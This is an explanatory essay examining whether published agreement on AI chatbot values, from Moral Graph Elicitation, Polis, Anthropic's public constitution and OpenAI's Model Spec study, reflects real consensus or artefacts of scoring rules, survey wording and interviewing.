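People could usually recognise their own views, which is encouraging for AI interviewers. But the random answers scored near the middle of the scale, and some participants said these answers were "nice" or general enough to cover any kind of value. A few rated both their own answer and its opposite highly because they saw something of themselves in each. Yun and colleagues found larger differences on the personal questions than on the two about society, which are closer to what a moral graph needs.

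If participants in the abortion trial had also rated a stranger's card, we would know how much of the 89.1% approval was due to the interview. If 40% had approved of the stranger's card, that would mean the interview had brought out something personal, whereas 85% would mean that participants would have approved of almost any well-written card.

### Agreement about advice

Even if every control had supported the finding, the agreement would be about how a chatbot should advise someone. People who disagree about abortion can agree on this for good reasons. They may think that a machine should not make the decision, that a frightened girl needs someone to listen to her, or that she should talk to people who know her. Similarly, parents who disagree about religion can agree on how a school counsellor should treat their children.

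This kind of agreement is useful to a company choosing how its chatbot should behave, but it does not show that the two sides want the same thing. An opponent of abortion may accept a chatbot that helps the girl reflect because the alternative is one that helps her book an appointment. We cannot tell from the published values whether that person would still approve if the girl reflected, chose an abortion and asked for the address of a clinic.

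The interviews also ask people which values they would use themselves, although a language model will be using them. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the best values for a human therapist may not suit an AI system. Chen and Xie (2026) explain in *The Alignment Target Problem* that people do not always judge humans and AI systems by the same standards. A participant might want a friend to argue with the girl but a chatbot to stay out of it. If a card does not record this difference, people could appear to agree about how to treat her when they agree only about what to allow a machine to say.

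### Later work has not repeated the trial

After the first trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute planned a much larger one, with 100 questions and participants from around the world, but no second trial of the full method with human participants seems to have appeared. The Institute's later projects turned to synthetic data, which a model generates without new interviews. Klingefjord's *Wise AI* describes a grant to generate such data based on theories of moral learning and fine-tune an open model with it, and the Institute's *Research Applications* lists a large synthetic moral graph for the same purpose. Synthetic data might help to train a wiser chatbot, but it can't show whether another group of people would reach the same agreement.

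Edelman and colleagues still regard Moral Graph Elicitation as a promising example of how to represent values. They ask whether it can work with larger and more diverse populations, and how to reliably tell an AI system's moral help from subtle manipulation. They also criticise methods that collect values as ordinary text, because it is hard to separate what users would have said themselves from suggestions they "simply accept". They believe a stricter definition of values offers some protection. Such a definition probably keeps out some slogans, but a participant who approves a card and three stories written by GPT-4 may also be accepting suggestions.

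The claim that Republicans and Democrats share these values so far depends on one trial, with one interviewer and one set of stories. In a discussion on the LessWrong forum, *new paper on aligning ai with human values*, one reader praised the work and asked whether the team had data on what happens if "you change the process along sensible-seeming axes". The reader also hoped future projects would tackle moral conflict, and thought it would be useful if a dozen groups worked on the problem independently.

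## How do voting platforms and company surveys arrive at shared principles?

Polis is a platform where people vote on one another's short statements. It informed Taiwan's national policy on ride-sharing, according to *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026). Polis relies on statistics and needs no language model, so a model's opinions can't explain the agreement found on it. The rule for choosing which statements to report can explain some of that agreement, as it can in the surveys that AI companies have built on similar ideas.

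### How Polis scores a statement

On Polis, participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Since nobody votes on everything, the software estimates the missing votes. It then maps the participants so that people who voted alike are close together, and divides them into clusters. *Opinion Groups*, a guide from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, describes these clusters as sets of people who tend to agree with each other.

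Another of its guides, The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, explains the score that Polis uses to find common ground. For each group, the software adds 1 to the number of agree votes and divides by the total number of votes plus 2. It then multiplies the results for all the groups together:

score = (1 + agrees₁)/(2 + votes₁) × … × (1 + agreesₖ)/(2 + votesₖ)

The extra 1 and 2 give a group that has not voted yet a neutral value of one half, and they matter little once a hundred people have voted. Here are two statements on which two groups of 100 people have voted:

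| Agree votes in group A | Agree votes in group B | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 91/102 × 91/102 = 0.80 |
| 95 | 40 | 96/102 × 41/102 = 0.38 |

About two-thirds of the voters agree with the second statement, but it scores less than half as much as the first. Because the groups' values are multiplied together, even a small group can nearly veto a statement. If all ten members of a group disagree, the group contributes a factor of 1/12, so the statement cannot score above about 0.08, however popular it is elsewhere.

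Scores from different consultations are hard to compare because each extra group multiplies the score by another number below 1. A statement with 90% approval in every group scores about 0.81 with two groups and 0.59 with five. Passing on a statement lowers its score as much as disagreeing does, since both add a vote without adding an agreement.

### The same votes can favour different statements

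Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, takes the lowest approval rate in any group instead of the product. Its organisers usually define the groups in advance, for example as Israelis and Palestinians. Blair and colleagues show that the two rules can disagree. Suppose 70 people belong to one group and 30 to another, and two statements each have 60 supporters:

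- The first has the support of 42 people in the large group and 18 in the small one, which is 60% of each.
- The second has the support of 30 people in the large group and all 30 in the small one.

Remesh ranks the first statement higher because its lowest approval rate is 60%, compared with 43% for the second. Polis ranks the second higher because 0.43 × 1 is more than 0.6 × 0.6. Polis would therefore present as common ground a statement that most of the larger group did not support.

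The choice of groups matters at least as much. Imagine a town with equal numbers of young and old people, and of left-wing and right-wing people at each age. In both parties, 90% of the young and 30% of the old approve of statement X. At both ages, 80% of the left and 40% of the right approve of statement Y. These are the products of the approval rates:

| | Groups based on party | Groups based on age |
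|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| Statement Y | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |

Grouping people by age instead of party changes the winning statement from X to Y, even though the votes are the same. In practice, the software forms the groups from the votes, so they also depend on which statements people submitted. The Computational Democracy Project itself warns that the score can vary significantly with the groups.

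Blair and colleagues propose dividing participants in many ways instead of one. To score a statement, their method takes each of the other statements in turn, separates the people who approve of it from those who don't, and checks how much support the scored statement has in both groups. It then averages the results. In their tests, scores of this kind were much more robust to missing votes than Polis's.

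### A list of top scorers always looks agreeable

Suppose two towns each vote on 275 statements, and each has two groups of 100 voters. In the first town, 250 statements get 95 agree votes from one group and 40 from the other, while 25 statements get 90 from both. In the second town, only 25 statements divide the groups, and 250 get 90 agree votes from both. If each town publishes its 25 highest-scoring statements, every statement on both lists will score 0.80. The lists show the same level of agreement, even though the first town's groups are divided on ten times as many statements as they agree on.

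When people submit more statements, more of them can win high approval in both groups by chance alone. If approval in each group were equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and independent of approval in the other, about 2% of statements would still have more than 85% approval in both. That is about six statements out of 275, and more than 20 out of 1,000.

The agreement on each of these statements may be real, but a list of winners can't show how much a population agrees. Readers also need the scores of the losing statements. Polis provides those, along with the statements that best distinguish each group, so the division is hidden only when someone reports only the top-scoring statements.

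### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into technology, used Polis to write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a written list of principles. A model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the chatbot learns from those choices. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, report that 1,002 American adults contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

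Polis found two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's earlier account of the project, reports "a high degree of consensus on most statements", and the scores support this. The 275 statements left after moderation scored from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. With two groups, a score of 0.70 means about 84% approval in each if both approve equally. Half of the statements scored at least that high, so selecting the highest-scoring statements did not create most of the agreement among the 275.

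The 275 statements were what remained after moderators removed about three-quarters of the originals, mostly for good reasons such as duplication, nonsense or abuse. But they also removed some that raised real questions. These included a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, which the researchers considered irrelevant because the model could not do so, and a proposal to keep AI from people with a criminal record. Anthropic acknowledges that reasonable people could disagree with these decisions.

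The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, then took the highest-scoring public statements until these also contained 95 ideas. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. Matching the number of ideas made the two constitutions easier to compare, but it also made the popularity required of a public principle depend on how many ideas a company document contained. If Anthropic's constitution had contained 30 ideas, the cut-off would have been higher and the public constitution would have looked more unanimous.

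The statements that missed the cut either were unpopular or divided the groups. The unpopular ones included suggestions that AI should have emotion or be an ordained minister. Huang and colleagues give two examples of divisive statements, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. A public constitution might have been most useful on questions like these. The researchers did not address how to trade off conflicting principles and left that to the model.

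The researchers had written both of those statements themselves, among 21 "seed" statements that showed the first participants what to submit. The selection mostly kept the less controversial seeds. The researchers had labelled eight of the 21 potentially controversial, including seeds on free speech, historical injustice and support for democracy. Only one of the eight, on conspiracy theories, has a close counterpart in the final constitution. At least nine of the other 13 appear there in much the same words, including the statement that the AI should not be threatening or aggressive.

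The seeds also make it harder to tell how many of Anthropic's principles the public reached independently. Huang and colleagues found that the public constitution and Anthropic's own overlapped by roughly 50% in their concepts, but five of those nine surviving seeds were adapted from Anthropic's principles. One of them, on respect for "freedom, universal equality, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination", is Anthropic's first example of a public principle that resembles its own. Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference, because only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. People did vote for these principles, so the support is real, but some of the overlap came from the seeds.

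The half that did not overlap is more informative, because it indicates that participants did more than approve what the company had already written. The public constitution put more emphasis than the company's on objectivity, on presenting all sides and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

Combining similar statements produced some principles that nobody had voted on. For example, the researchers merged separate statements about racist remarks, encouraging racism, and discrimination based on race or sexual preference into a single principle. These statements are similar enough that most supporters of one would probably accept the others. But Anthropic notes that keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better, because an idea that many people submitted would have carried more weight.

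Huang and colleagues conclude that public participation could "potentially transcend partisan divides", but the project did not test this. It matched its sample to the population on age, gender, income and geography, and the published analysis does not compare Democrats with Republicans. The two opinion groups are clusters of people who voted alike on the platform, and either could contain supporters of both parties.

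The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. One test compared the models' answers with Americans' answers to opinion polls. The model with the public constitution matched every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, slightly less closely than the other model did. Huang and colleagues think this is because the first model declined to give an opinion more often. Rules that appeal to both sides can produce a chatbot that doesn't represent either side's opinions, and both sides may want that.

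### What does 80% agreement with OpenAI mean?

In OpenAI's 2025 study, about 1,000 people in 19 countries looked at between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot and ranked four possible answers to each. The study did not ask them to approve any principles. GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI reports that people agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time.

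This design has an advantage over a vote on principles, because participants judged actual answers and could not simply approve of a pleasant phrase. But they never reviewed the Model Spec, so they agreed with one model's interpretation of it.

OpenAI does not say how much agreement chance alone would produce, which depends on what counts as agreement. Someone ranking the four answers at random would, on average, order 50% of pairs the same way as the model, choose the same best answer 25% of the time, and produce the same complete order about 4% of the time. OpenAI's later work compares pairs, so 50% is the most likely baseline. If so, 80% is well above chance, but only 60% of the way from chance to complete agreement.

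The choice of answers could account for much of the rest. Suppose one of the four answers is plainly worse than the others, and both the person and the model put it last. They then agree on the three pairs that include it, and even if they agree on the other three pairs only half the time, their overall agreement is 75%. OpenAI tried to avoid easy choices by selecting requests where the ideal answer may be subjective and by writing three of the four answers to reflect different realistic opinions. But it acknowledges that its choice of requests shaped the feedback.

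The ranker had also already learned from data on human preferences, which OpenAI says probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec. It may therefore have agreed with people partly because it could predict what they like. Researchers could test this by having the same model rank the answers without the Model Spec, or with another company's rules. If it still agreed with people 78% of the time, the Model Spec would explain little of the agreement, but a fall to 60% would show that the Model Spec's content matters.

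Agreement was high on principles about honesty, fairness and objectivity. The gaps were mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. An average agreement of 80% can hide much conflict on these topics if the study also includes many requests about topics such as admitting uncertainty. Participants also judged each answer in isolation, so, as OpenAI notes, they could rank answers about erotica without having to consider children's safety.

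OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec. In one procedure, a model suggested changes and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the participants. This is a reasonable way to respond to the public, but any higher agreement on the same data would result from the editing. OpenAI adopted some proposals, rejected or postponed others, and did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

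### One set of answers, two lists

Participants in OpenAI's study also rated six criteria for judging answers to each request, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). OpenAI published the results in two versions. The full version has about 15 criteria per request, some of which contradict each other. The core version keeps up to four that are highly rated and compatible.

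One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. In the full version, one participant's criterion is to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another's is to include relevant Islamic context. Neither appears in the core version, which lists a neutral and culturally sensitive tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. Someone who read only the core version would not know that participants had disagreed about religion.

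The core version can include contested positions. If a parent wants to talk to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", then under the core version the chatbot should affirm same-sex relationships as morally equal to heterosexual ones, which many people around the world would reject. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views among the participants, so it shows what was popular more than what everyone shared.

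The scoring formula for the full version also reflects a choice about whose views count. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so a criterion that 16 people rate at 6 on average gets a weight of 12. A criterion that one person writes and rates at 10 gets a weight of 10, almost as much. Adding up the ratings instead would give them weights of 96 and 10.

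To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. When the criteria favoured one answer over another, individual participants agreed a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But when the researchers averaged everyone's rankings for each request, the criteria agreed with the averaged ranking on about 75% of the pairs.

Averaging people's preferences can raise measured agreement even if no one changes their mind. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a model that always chooses A matches 60% of individuals, but it matches the crowd's ranking every time. The core version predicted the crowd's ranking as well as the full one did (76% against 75%). But averaging removes most of the conflict from that ranking, so the conflicting criteria may still matter a lot to the people who wrote them.

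OpenAI's own models generally satisfied about two of the four core criteria, which describe what participants most wanted. This result measures the models' behaviour rather than the Model Spec, so it doesn't contradict the 80% agreement with OpenAI's rules. Both results come from people in the same study, and they show how much the apparent agreement with OpenAI depends on the question.

### Several statements instead of one

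Nothing forces a designer to look for a single shared position. Generative social choice, which combines voting theory with language models, returns several statements and gives each viewpoint a share that matches its support. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, tried it on abortion policy. They surveyed 100 Americans and aimed for five statements, so each statement had to represent 20 people. In outline, the method works as follows:

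1. GPT-4o reads what everyone has written and drafts statements that some group of 20 people would rate highly. It also predicts each person's rating.
2. The system picks the statement whose 20 strongest supporters like it best, judging by the least satisfied of the 20.
3. It sets those 20 people aside, because they now have a statement, and repeats the process with the other 80 until everyone has one.

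If the model's predictions were perfect, this would guarantee that no 20 people would all rate the same other statement at or above some level of approval while each rated their assigned statement below it. The predictions were fairly good, with an average error of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale.

Fish and colleagues then showed the five statements to a new sample of 100 Americans and matched 20 people to each. 84 people said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. Satisfaction was remarkably high for such a divisive subject, but this doesn't show that the 100 people agreed with one another, because they were happy with five different statements. Having five to choose from also makes it easier to find one that suits each person, just as having 275 makes it easier to find one that suits everybody.

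The definition of representation can affect how specific the statements are, even when the participants and the language model stay the same. Fish and colleagues require one statement to capture a person's whole view. They considered counting partial agreement with several statements instead, but concluded that this would produce "slates of vague, inoffensive statements".

A list of different views can mislead too. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a follow-up also called *Generative Social Choice*, describe nine people who share an opinion and one who holds the opposite. A report with one sentence for each side would make the group look evenly split. Their version of the method limits the total number of words and divides them in proportion to support, so the nine would get 90% of the text. They tested it on drug reviews and on a Polis consultation about improving a city, where it represented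 people better than four simpler methods.

These methods can summarize the same group's views differently. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 50 want a chatbot to present both sides of political issues, 30 want it to give its honest opinion, and 20 want it to refuse to discuss politics. Nearly all of them think it should be respectful. Polis's top statement would be that the chatbot should be respectful. A proportional list of ten statements would include five about presenting both sides, three about giving an honest opinion and two about refusing, and might not mention respect. Both reports would be accurate, but a company that read only the first would still not know what its chatbot should say about an election.

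### Who can block a statement?

Sometimes a group needs a single text. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, argue that the Habermas Machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, is poorly suited to choosing one because it lets a slight majority override everyone else. They imagine a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. The insulting statement wins if a bare majority prefers it and voters see the neutral ones as interchangeable.

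They propose giving each group a veto in proportion to its size. A group with 30% of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to it. A small minority can therefore block the insult, since its members would prefer any of the other 99. The statements that no group can block make up what voting theorists call the proportional veto core.

The veto depends on which statements are possible, and when a language model writes the statements, the possibilities depend on the model. In the earlier example about the voting age, two of the five people favour For, two favour Against and one favours Mild, which the other four rank second. Suppose the model is equally likely to write For, Against and Mild. The two supporters are 40% of the group, so they can block a statement if they prefer more than 60% of the possible statements to it. They prefer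 two-thirds of the statements, For and Mild, to Against, so they block Against. The two opponents block For in the same way, which leaves only Mild.

Now suppose the model writes some version of For 70% of the time, and Against and Mild 15% of the time each. The two supporters prefer 70% of the possible statements to Mild, so they can block it, and they can still block Against. The two opponents prefer only 30% of the statements to For, which is no longer enough to block it. For becomes the only acceptable common ground, although none of the five people has changed their opinion.

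The Schulze method would choose Mild in both cases, because extra versions of For do not help For win. This prevents a model from winning by repetition, but the method does not guarantee minorities any protection. The proportional veto does protect them, though it gives more influence to whoever sets up the model. Chooi and colleagues recognise this and say that voters should broadly accept the source of the statements. So far they have tested their approach only on preferences that ChatGPT simulated, where the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that a sizeable group would have wanted to block.

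## Can wording and interviewing create agreement?

Polis asks people to approve or reject short statements, and an AI interviewer asks them to approve a description of their own values. In both cases, some of the approval may come from how they are asked. Survey researchers have measured such effects for more than eighty years, so we can estimate roughly how much agreement each effect could produce.

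### Some people say yes to either side

In survey research, acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of what it says. People may do this because of their personality, out of deference to whoever is asking, or because agreeing is easier when they don't know the answer. To detect it, researchers randomly split a sample in half, then present a statement to one half and its opposite to the other.

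Suppose 80% of the first half agree that a chatbot should present both sides of political questions, and 35% of the second half agree that it should not. If everyone answers, the two figures should add up to 100%. They add up to 115%, which suggests that about 15% of people would say yes to either statement, while 65% consistently favour presenting both sides and 20% consistently oppose it. Nobody knows what the 15% think. A common correction in effect divides them evenly between the two sides, which puts support at 72.5% instead of 80%.

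Hill and Roberts (2021), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, used this method on 53 questions about political facts, rumours and conspiracy theories in the United States and China. On all but one, the original wording gave a higher estimate of belief than the reversed wording. The gap was tiny on a few questions and very large on others. When they asked Americans whether the FBI director had alerted Congress to new Clinton emails in October 2016, the estimate was 64% with one wording and 22% with the other.

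Careless and dishonest respondents seem to have caused much of this. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* (Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein, 2026) repeated part of the American experiment on two online panels. The average gap was about 12 percentage points on the panel that Hill and Roberts had used, but only 5 on a better one. Attention checks did not fully fix the worse panel. The correction removes half the gap, so acquiescence would inflate agreement by two or three points on the better panel and about six on the other.

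Those questions were about facts, but YouGov found an effect of similar size on a question of opinion. When it asked Britons whether they agreed that their government was not doing enough to help Ukraine, 22% did. When it asked whether the government was doing too little, too much or about the right amount, 17% chose "too little".

### "Forbid" and "not allow"

Another well-known wording effect makes people more likely to say no. In 1941 Donald Rugg published an experiment in which some Americans were asked whether the government should allow public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should forbid them. About 75% would not allow the speeches, but only 54% would forbid them, even though the two questions seem to mean the same thing.

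*The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* traces the difference to how people turn an attitude into an answer. Someone who is mildly uneasy about the speeches may say no to both questions because allowing them sounds like approval and forbidding them sounds harsh. *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) reports that a review of many such experiments found the effect is large on average but varies a lot and is sometimes reversed.

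Kamoen and her colleagues also ran twelve experiments of their own, in which people rated texts they had just read. Readers judged a text to be more personal when asked how impersonal it was than when asked how personal it was, by 0.59 points on a scale of about seven. For comparison, in the early version of the Habermas Machine, leaving out a person's opinion lowered their agreement with the group statement by 0.47 points. The two scales measure different things, but researchers who rely on ratings of a text should not draw strong conclusions from a half-point difference unless they have tried more than one wording.

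### Reasons inside the question

YouGov ran another experiment on whether Britain should leave the European Convention on Human Rights, an issue on which many people have no firm view. It randomly gave each respondent one of three questions:

| Wording | Leave | Stay | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should leave, to better control who comes in and out | 38% | 41% | 21% |
| Should remain, so that everyone has strict legal protection of their rights | 21% | 61% | 18% |
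| Should the UK withdraw or stay? | 20% | 48% | 32% |

Adding a clause that gave a reason to leave raised support for leaving by 18 points over the neutral wording, and adding a reason to stay raised support for staying by 13. Much of the change seems to have come from people who would otherwise have been undecided. Many people are probably just as undecided about the values a chatbot should follow.

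An earlier question can supply a reason too. In the Cold War experiment, asking first about American reporters in Russia raised support for admitting communist reporters by 36 points. Researchers can vary the fixed order of a printed questionnaire and test the effect, and Pew Research Center often tries out new questions in focus groups and trial interviews. Researchers can't test a follow-up question in advance if a chatbot makes it up during a conversation, but they can test the chatbot's general behaviour.

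### Do people tell a machine more?

People also tend to give answers that seem respectable, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. This bias could create false agreement if both sides hide the same unpopular view. An AI interviewer might reduce it, because people may care less about how they appear to a machine.

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) found a hint of this. They randomly assigned 41 university students to a typed interview with a trained person or a small language model about times they had needed help with their studies. All the students had a button for skipping questions. Five of the 20 interviewed by the model used it, and none of the 21 interviewed by a person did. Students may find it less awkward to refuse to answer a machine. But the model also asked more questions, an average of 31 compared with 14, so the students may have tired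 of them.

The students wrote about 65% more text for the model in total, but this does not show that they were more candid. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) asked about sensitive subjects such as crime and personal finances, and most respondents later said they were at least as comfortable with an AI interviewer as with a human. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, calls for more research to confirm this. People who feel comfortable can still give respectable answers. If AI interviewers reduce the pressure to do so, they should uncover more disagreement than human interviewers, so social desirability is not a good explanation for agreement that appears only in AI interviews.

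### A description that fits everyone

*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes the Barnum effect as people's tendency to accept vague, general personality descriptions as uniquely applicable to themselves. It is also called the Forer effect, after the psychologist Bertram Forer. In the 1940s he gave 39 students the same personality sketch, which each thought was individual, and they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5 on average. People accept such descriptions most readily when they are favourable.

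The sketch may well have fitted the students, but they were wrong to think it had been written about them in particular. Similarly, two political opponents who approve the same general statement may really agree on it, but their approval is weak evidence that the system learned anything about either of them or found common ground that was hard to see.

A values card could easily produce the Barnum effect, since it describes what a person cares about in words chosen to sound worthwhile. This is another reason to compare the 89.1% who felt well represented in the abortion trial with ratings of a stranger's card. The effect can't explain everything, though, since people in the month-long chatbot study could usually tell their own views from random ones.

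People may also say yes just because a chatbot asks whether it has understood them. In an experiment with 1,800 Americans, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, had a chatbot put some people's written answers into categories and ask whether it had chosen correctly. Human coders later judged a sample of the same choices:

| Subject | Respondents who confirmed the category | Categories the coders accepted |
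|---|---|---|
| Most important national issue | 96% | 80% |
| State of the economy | 96% | 91% |
| Reason for that opinion | 96% | 67% |
| Preferred news source | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |

Respondents accepted about 95% of the chatbot's choices on average, and the coders accepted about 75%. Respondents sometimes know better than a coder what they meant, so not all of the difference is error. But respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while the coders thought it was right for 10% to 40% of answers. Barari and colleagues conclude that respondents were biased towards saying yes.

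In the abortion trial, 95% of participants said that a card merged with other people's represented them well. Barari's respondents accepted categories at almost exactly the same rate, though coders often thought those categories were wrong. A 95% approval rate therefore does not rule out that the merged cards were inaccurate, although the comparison does not show that they were.

### Do follow-up questions lead?

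*SparkMe* (2026), which describes an AI interviewer, counts a question as leading if it introduces new content, presupposes something or evaluates the person's answer. Suppose someone says a decision about a pregnancy was hard. "What made it hard?" follows from what they said, while "Who was putting pressure on you?" presupposes that someone was. A person who answers the second question may end up with a card about freedom from pressure, even if they had been thinking about money.

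The evidence on simple follow-up questions is fairly reassuring. In another part of their experiment, Barari and colleagues' chatbot asked people to say more about their answers. The answers became more specific and better explained, and the mix of categories remained similar to that in the other versions of the survey. But the chatbot could ask only one follow-up per question. In an interview about values, each question builds on earlier ones, so a small push early on can affect everything that follows.

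Participants in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) rated an AI interviewer as impartial, but their ratings can't settle whether it led them, because people who are led gently may not notice. Guven and colleagues told both their human and AI interviewers to avoid leading questions, but did not measure how well they followed that instruction. A better test would be to have coders from both parties read the transcripts of the abortion interviews and mark every idea that the chatbot mentioned first. If most of the ideas on the finished cards came from the chatbot, approval of those cards would be weak evidence of what people had believed beforehand.

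### Writing with an opinionated assistant

A writing assistant can influence people without asking them anything. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions they expressed in the post, according to independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

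*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens. People who write with suggestions appearing at the cursor spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and developing the assistant's. This fits Zaller and Feldman's account of survey answers, in which people respond from whichever considerations come to mind. If the assistant supplies the first consideration, the writer may never think of the one they would have come up with alone.

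*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) looks instead at readers, who may get a different impression of a writer's opinions when AI has helped with the text. Both effects matter when participants write opinions for a system to combine. If many of them use similar assistants, their opinions could look alike before the system combines them.

Jakesch's study used a deliberately one-sided assistant and measured attitudes straight afterwards, so it doesn't show that an ordinary assistant would have the same effect or that the change would last.

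### A chatbot that prepares people to disagree

A language model can also help people think before they talk to one another. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), police use of live facial recognition, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters.

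Participants first read a neutral briefing and rated the policy from 1 to 7. They then spent seven minutes talking to a chatbot, answering questions in writing by themselves, or watching an unrelated video. The chatbot asked about their reasons, their assumptions and how an opponent might think, and it was instructed not to persuade them, praise their position or try to make them less extreme. The written questions were similar. Finally, each group discussed the policy by text for ten minutes, without any AI.

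The discussions were better after the chatbot than after the video, with an effect size of 0.31, meaning about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The chatbot also did better than solitary writing (0.27), and it mostly helped groups whose members disagreed at the start. Chatbot groups seemed to make more effort to build consensus (0.21), but this result was not statistically significant.

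The scores came from the same language model that ran the chatbot, so they may be biased towards the kind of discussion the chatbot encourages. A second Google model gave the groups similar scores. Human ratings of 108 messages agreed fairly well with the total scores, but hardly at all with the scores for respect towards the groups a policy affects.

Opinions within groups moved closer together during the discussion in all three conditions. The gap between the most extreme members shrank by 0.56 points after the chatbot, 0.45 after writing and 0.37 after the video. Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have prepared people for deeper consensus. They report that each reduction was significant, but not whether the chatbot's was significantly larger than the others.

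The chatbot mainly led people to reconsider earlier. About 30% of those who talked to it changed their rating before the discussion, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. The video had nothing to do with the policy, so the 17% shows how unstable survey answers are. By the end, people in all three conditions had changed their ratings by about the same amount and in the same direction.

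Three different kinds of preparation led to similar changes of opinion, which counts in favour of formed agreement and is some evidence that the chatbot did not steer people. But formed agreement has to last, and a session of about half an hour cannot show whether it did. Opinions also converged without the chatbot, so most of the convergence came from the discussion. The experiment shows that a chatbot can help people give better reasons to those who disagree with them, which makes formed agreement more likely but does not show that it occurred.

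### Which effects are large enough?

Acquiescence is too small to explain most of the agreement reported so far. Half of the statements in Anthropic's public constitution project had a score equivalent to at least 84% approval in both opinion groups. Subtracting two or three points, or even six, would still leave a large majority. Acquiescence also does little to hide a real division. If 80% of one party and 20% of the other favour a rule, and 15% of each party say yes to everything, the measured support will be 83% and 32%.

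A tendency to say yes cannot explain OpenAI's results either, because participants ranked answers instead of agreeing with statements. It also doesn't easily explain the convergence in the Habermas Machine experiments. Participants answered the same questions before and after, so a constant tendency to say yes would mostly cancel out.

Replacing "forbid" with "not allow" can create or destroy a narrow majority, but an 84% majority would probably remain a majority after a change of 21 points. The effect matters most for principles that barely pass a cut-off.

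Reasons built into a question, and earlier questions that bring reasons to mind, could explain much more. In the experiments described here, they changed answers by 13 to 36 points, and they can push both parties in the same direction. After participants in the Habermas Machine groups read group statements chosen for their appeal, their views converged by the equivalent of about one person in 25 switching sides. One-sided reasons could easily produce a change of that size, and could also explain much of the approval for the abortion trial's one-sided stories.

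Wording and interviewing could most easily explain the figures for how well people feel represented, since both the Barnum effect and the habit of saying yes to a chatbot would raise them. Wording explains much less well why Americans on the left and right ranked everyday wrongs almost identically. They chose the worse of two acts, so they had no statement to agree with and no flattering description to accept.

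## Does agreement survive when principles become specific cases?

People may understand and sincerely approve of the statement "AI should respect people's autonomy" and still hold opposite views on how an AI should reply to a particular user. Better wording and a more careful interviewer would not remove this disagreement, because it comes from how general the statement is. Political scientists have studied the gap between principles and cases since the 1950s, mostly by asking Americans about democracy.

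### Democracy in general and in particular

Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, interviewed a random 1% of registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Between 94.7% and 98.0% agreed with each of five general statements, such as that democracy is the best form of government and that the minority should be free to criticise majority decisions.

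It also had ten statements about how to apply the principles. For example, the principle that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy implies that people who pay no tax should be able to vote in a city referendum on spending taxes. Voters did not reach 90% agreement on any of the ten. Opinion in both cities was closer to an even split than to unanimity on six of them, including whether a communist should be allowed to make a speech in favour of communism and whether someone should be allowed to speak against churches and religion. Even among highly educated voters, 75.8% in Ann Arbor and 81.5% in Tallahassee wanted only taxpayers to vote in the referendum.

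The division over the specific statements did not come mainly from a tendency to say yes. Agreeing was the democratic answer to all five general statements but to only four of the ten specific ones, so yes-saying could have produced agreement on the first set and division on the second. But three of those four were among the six specific statements that divided both cities.

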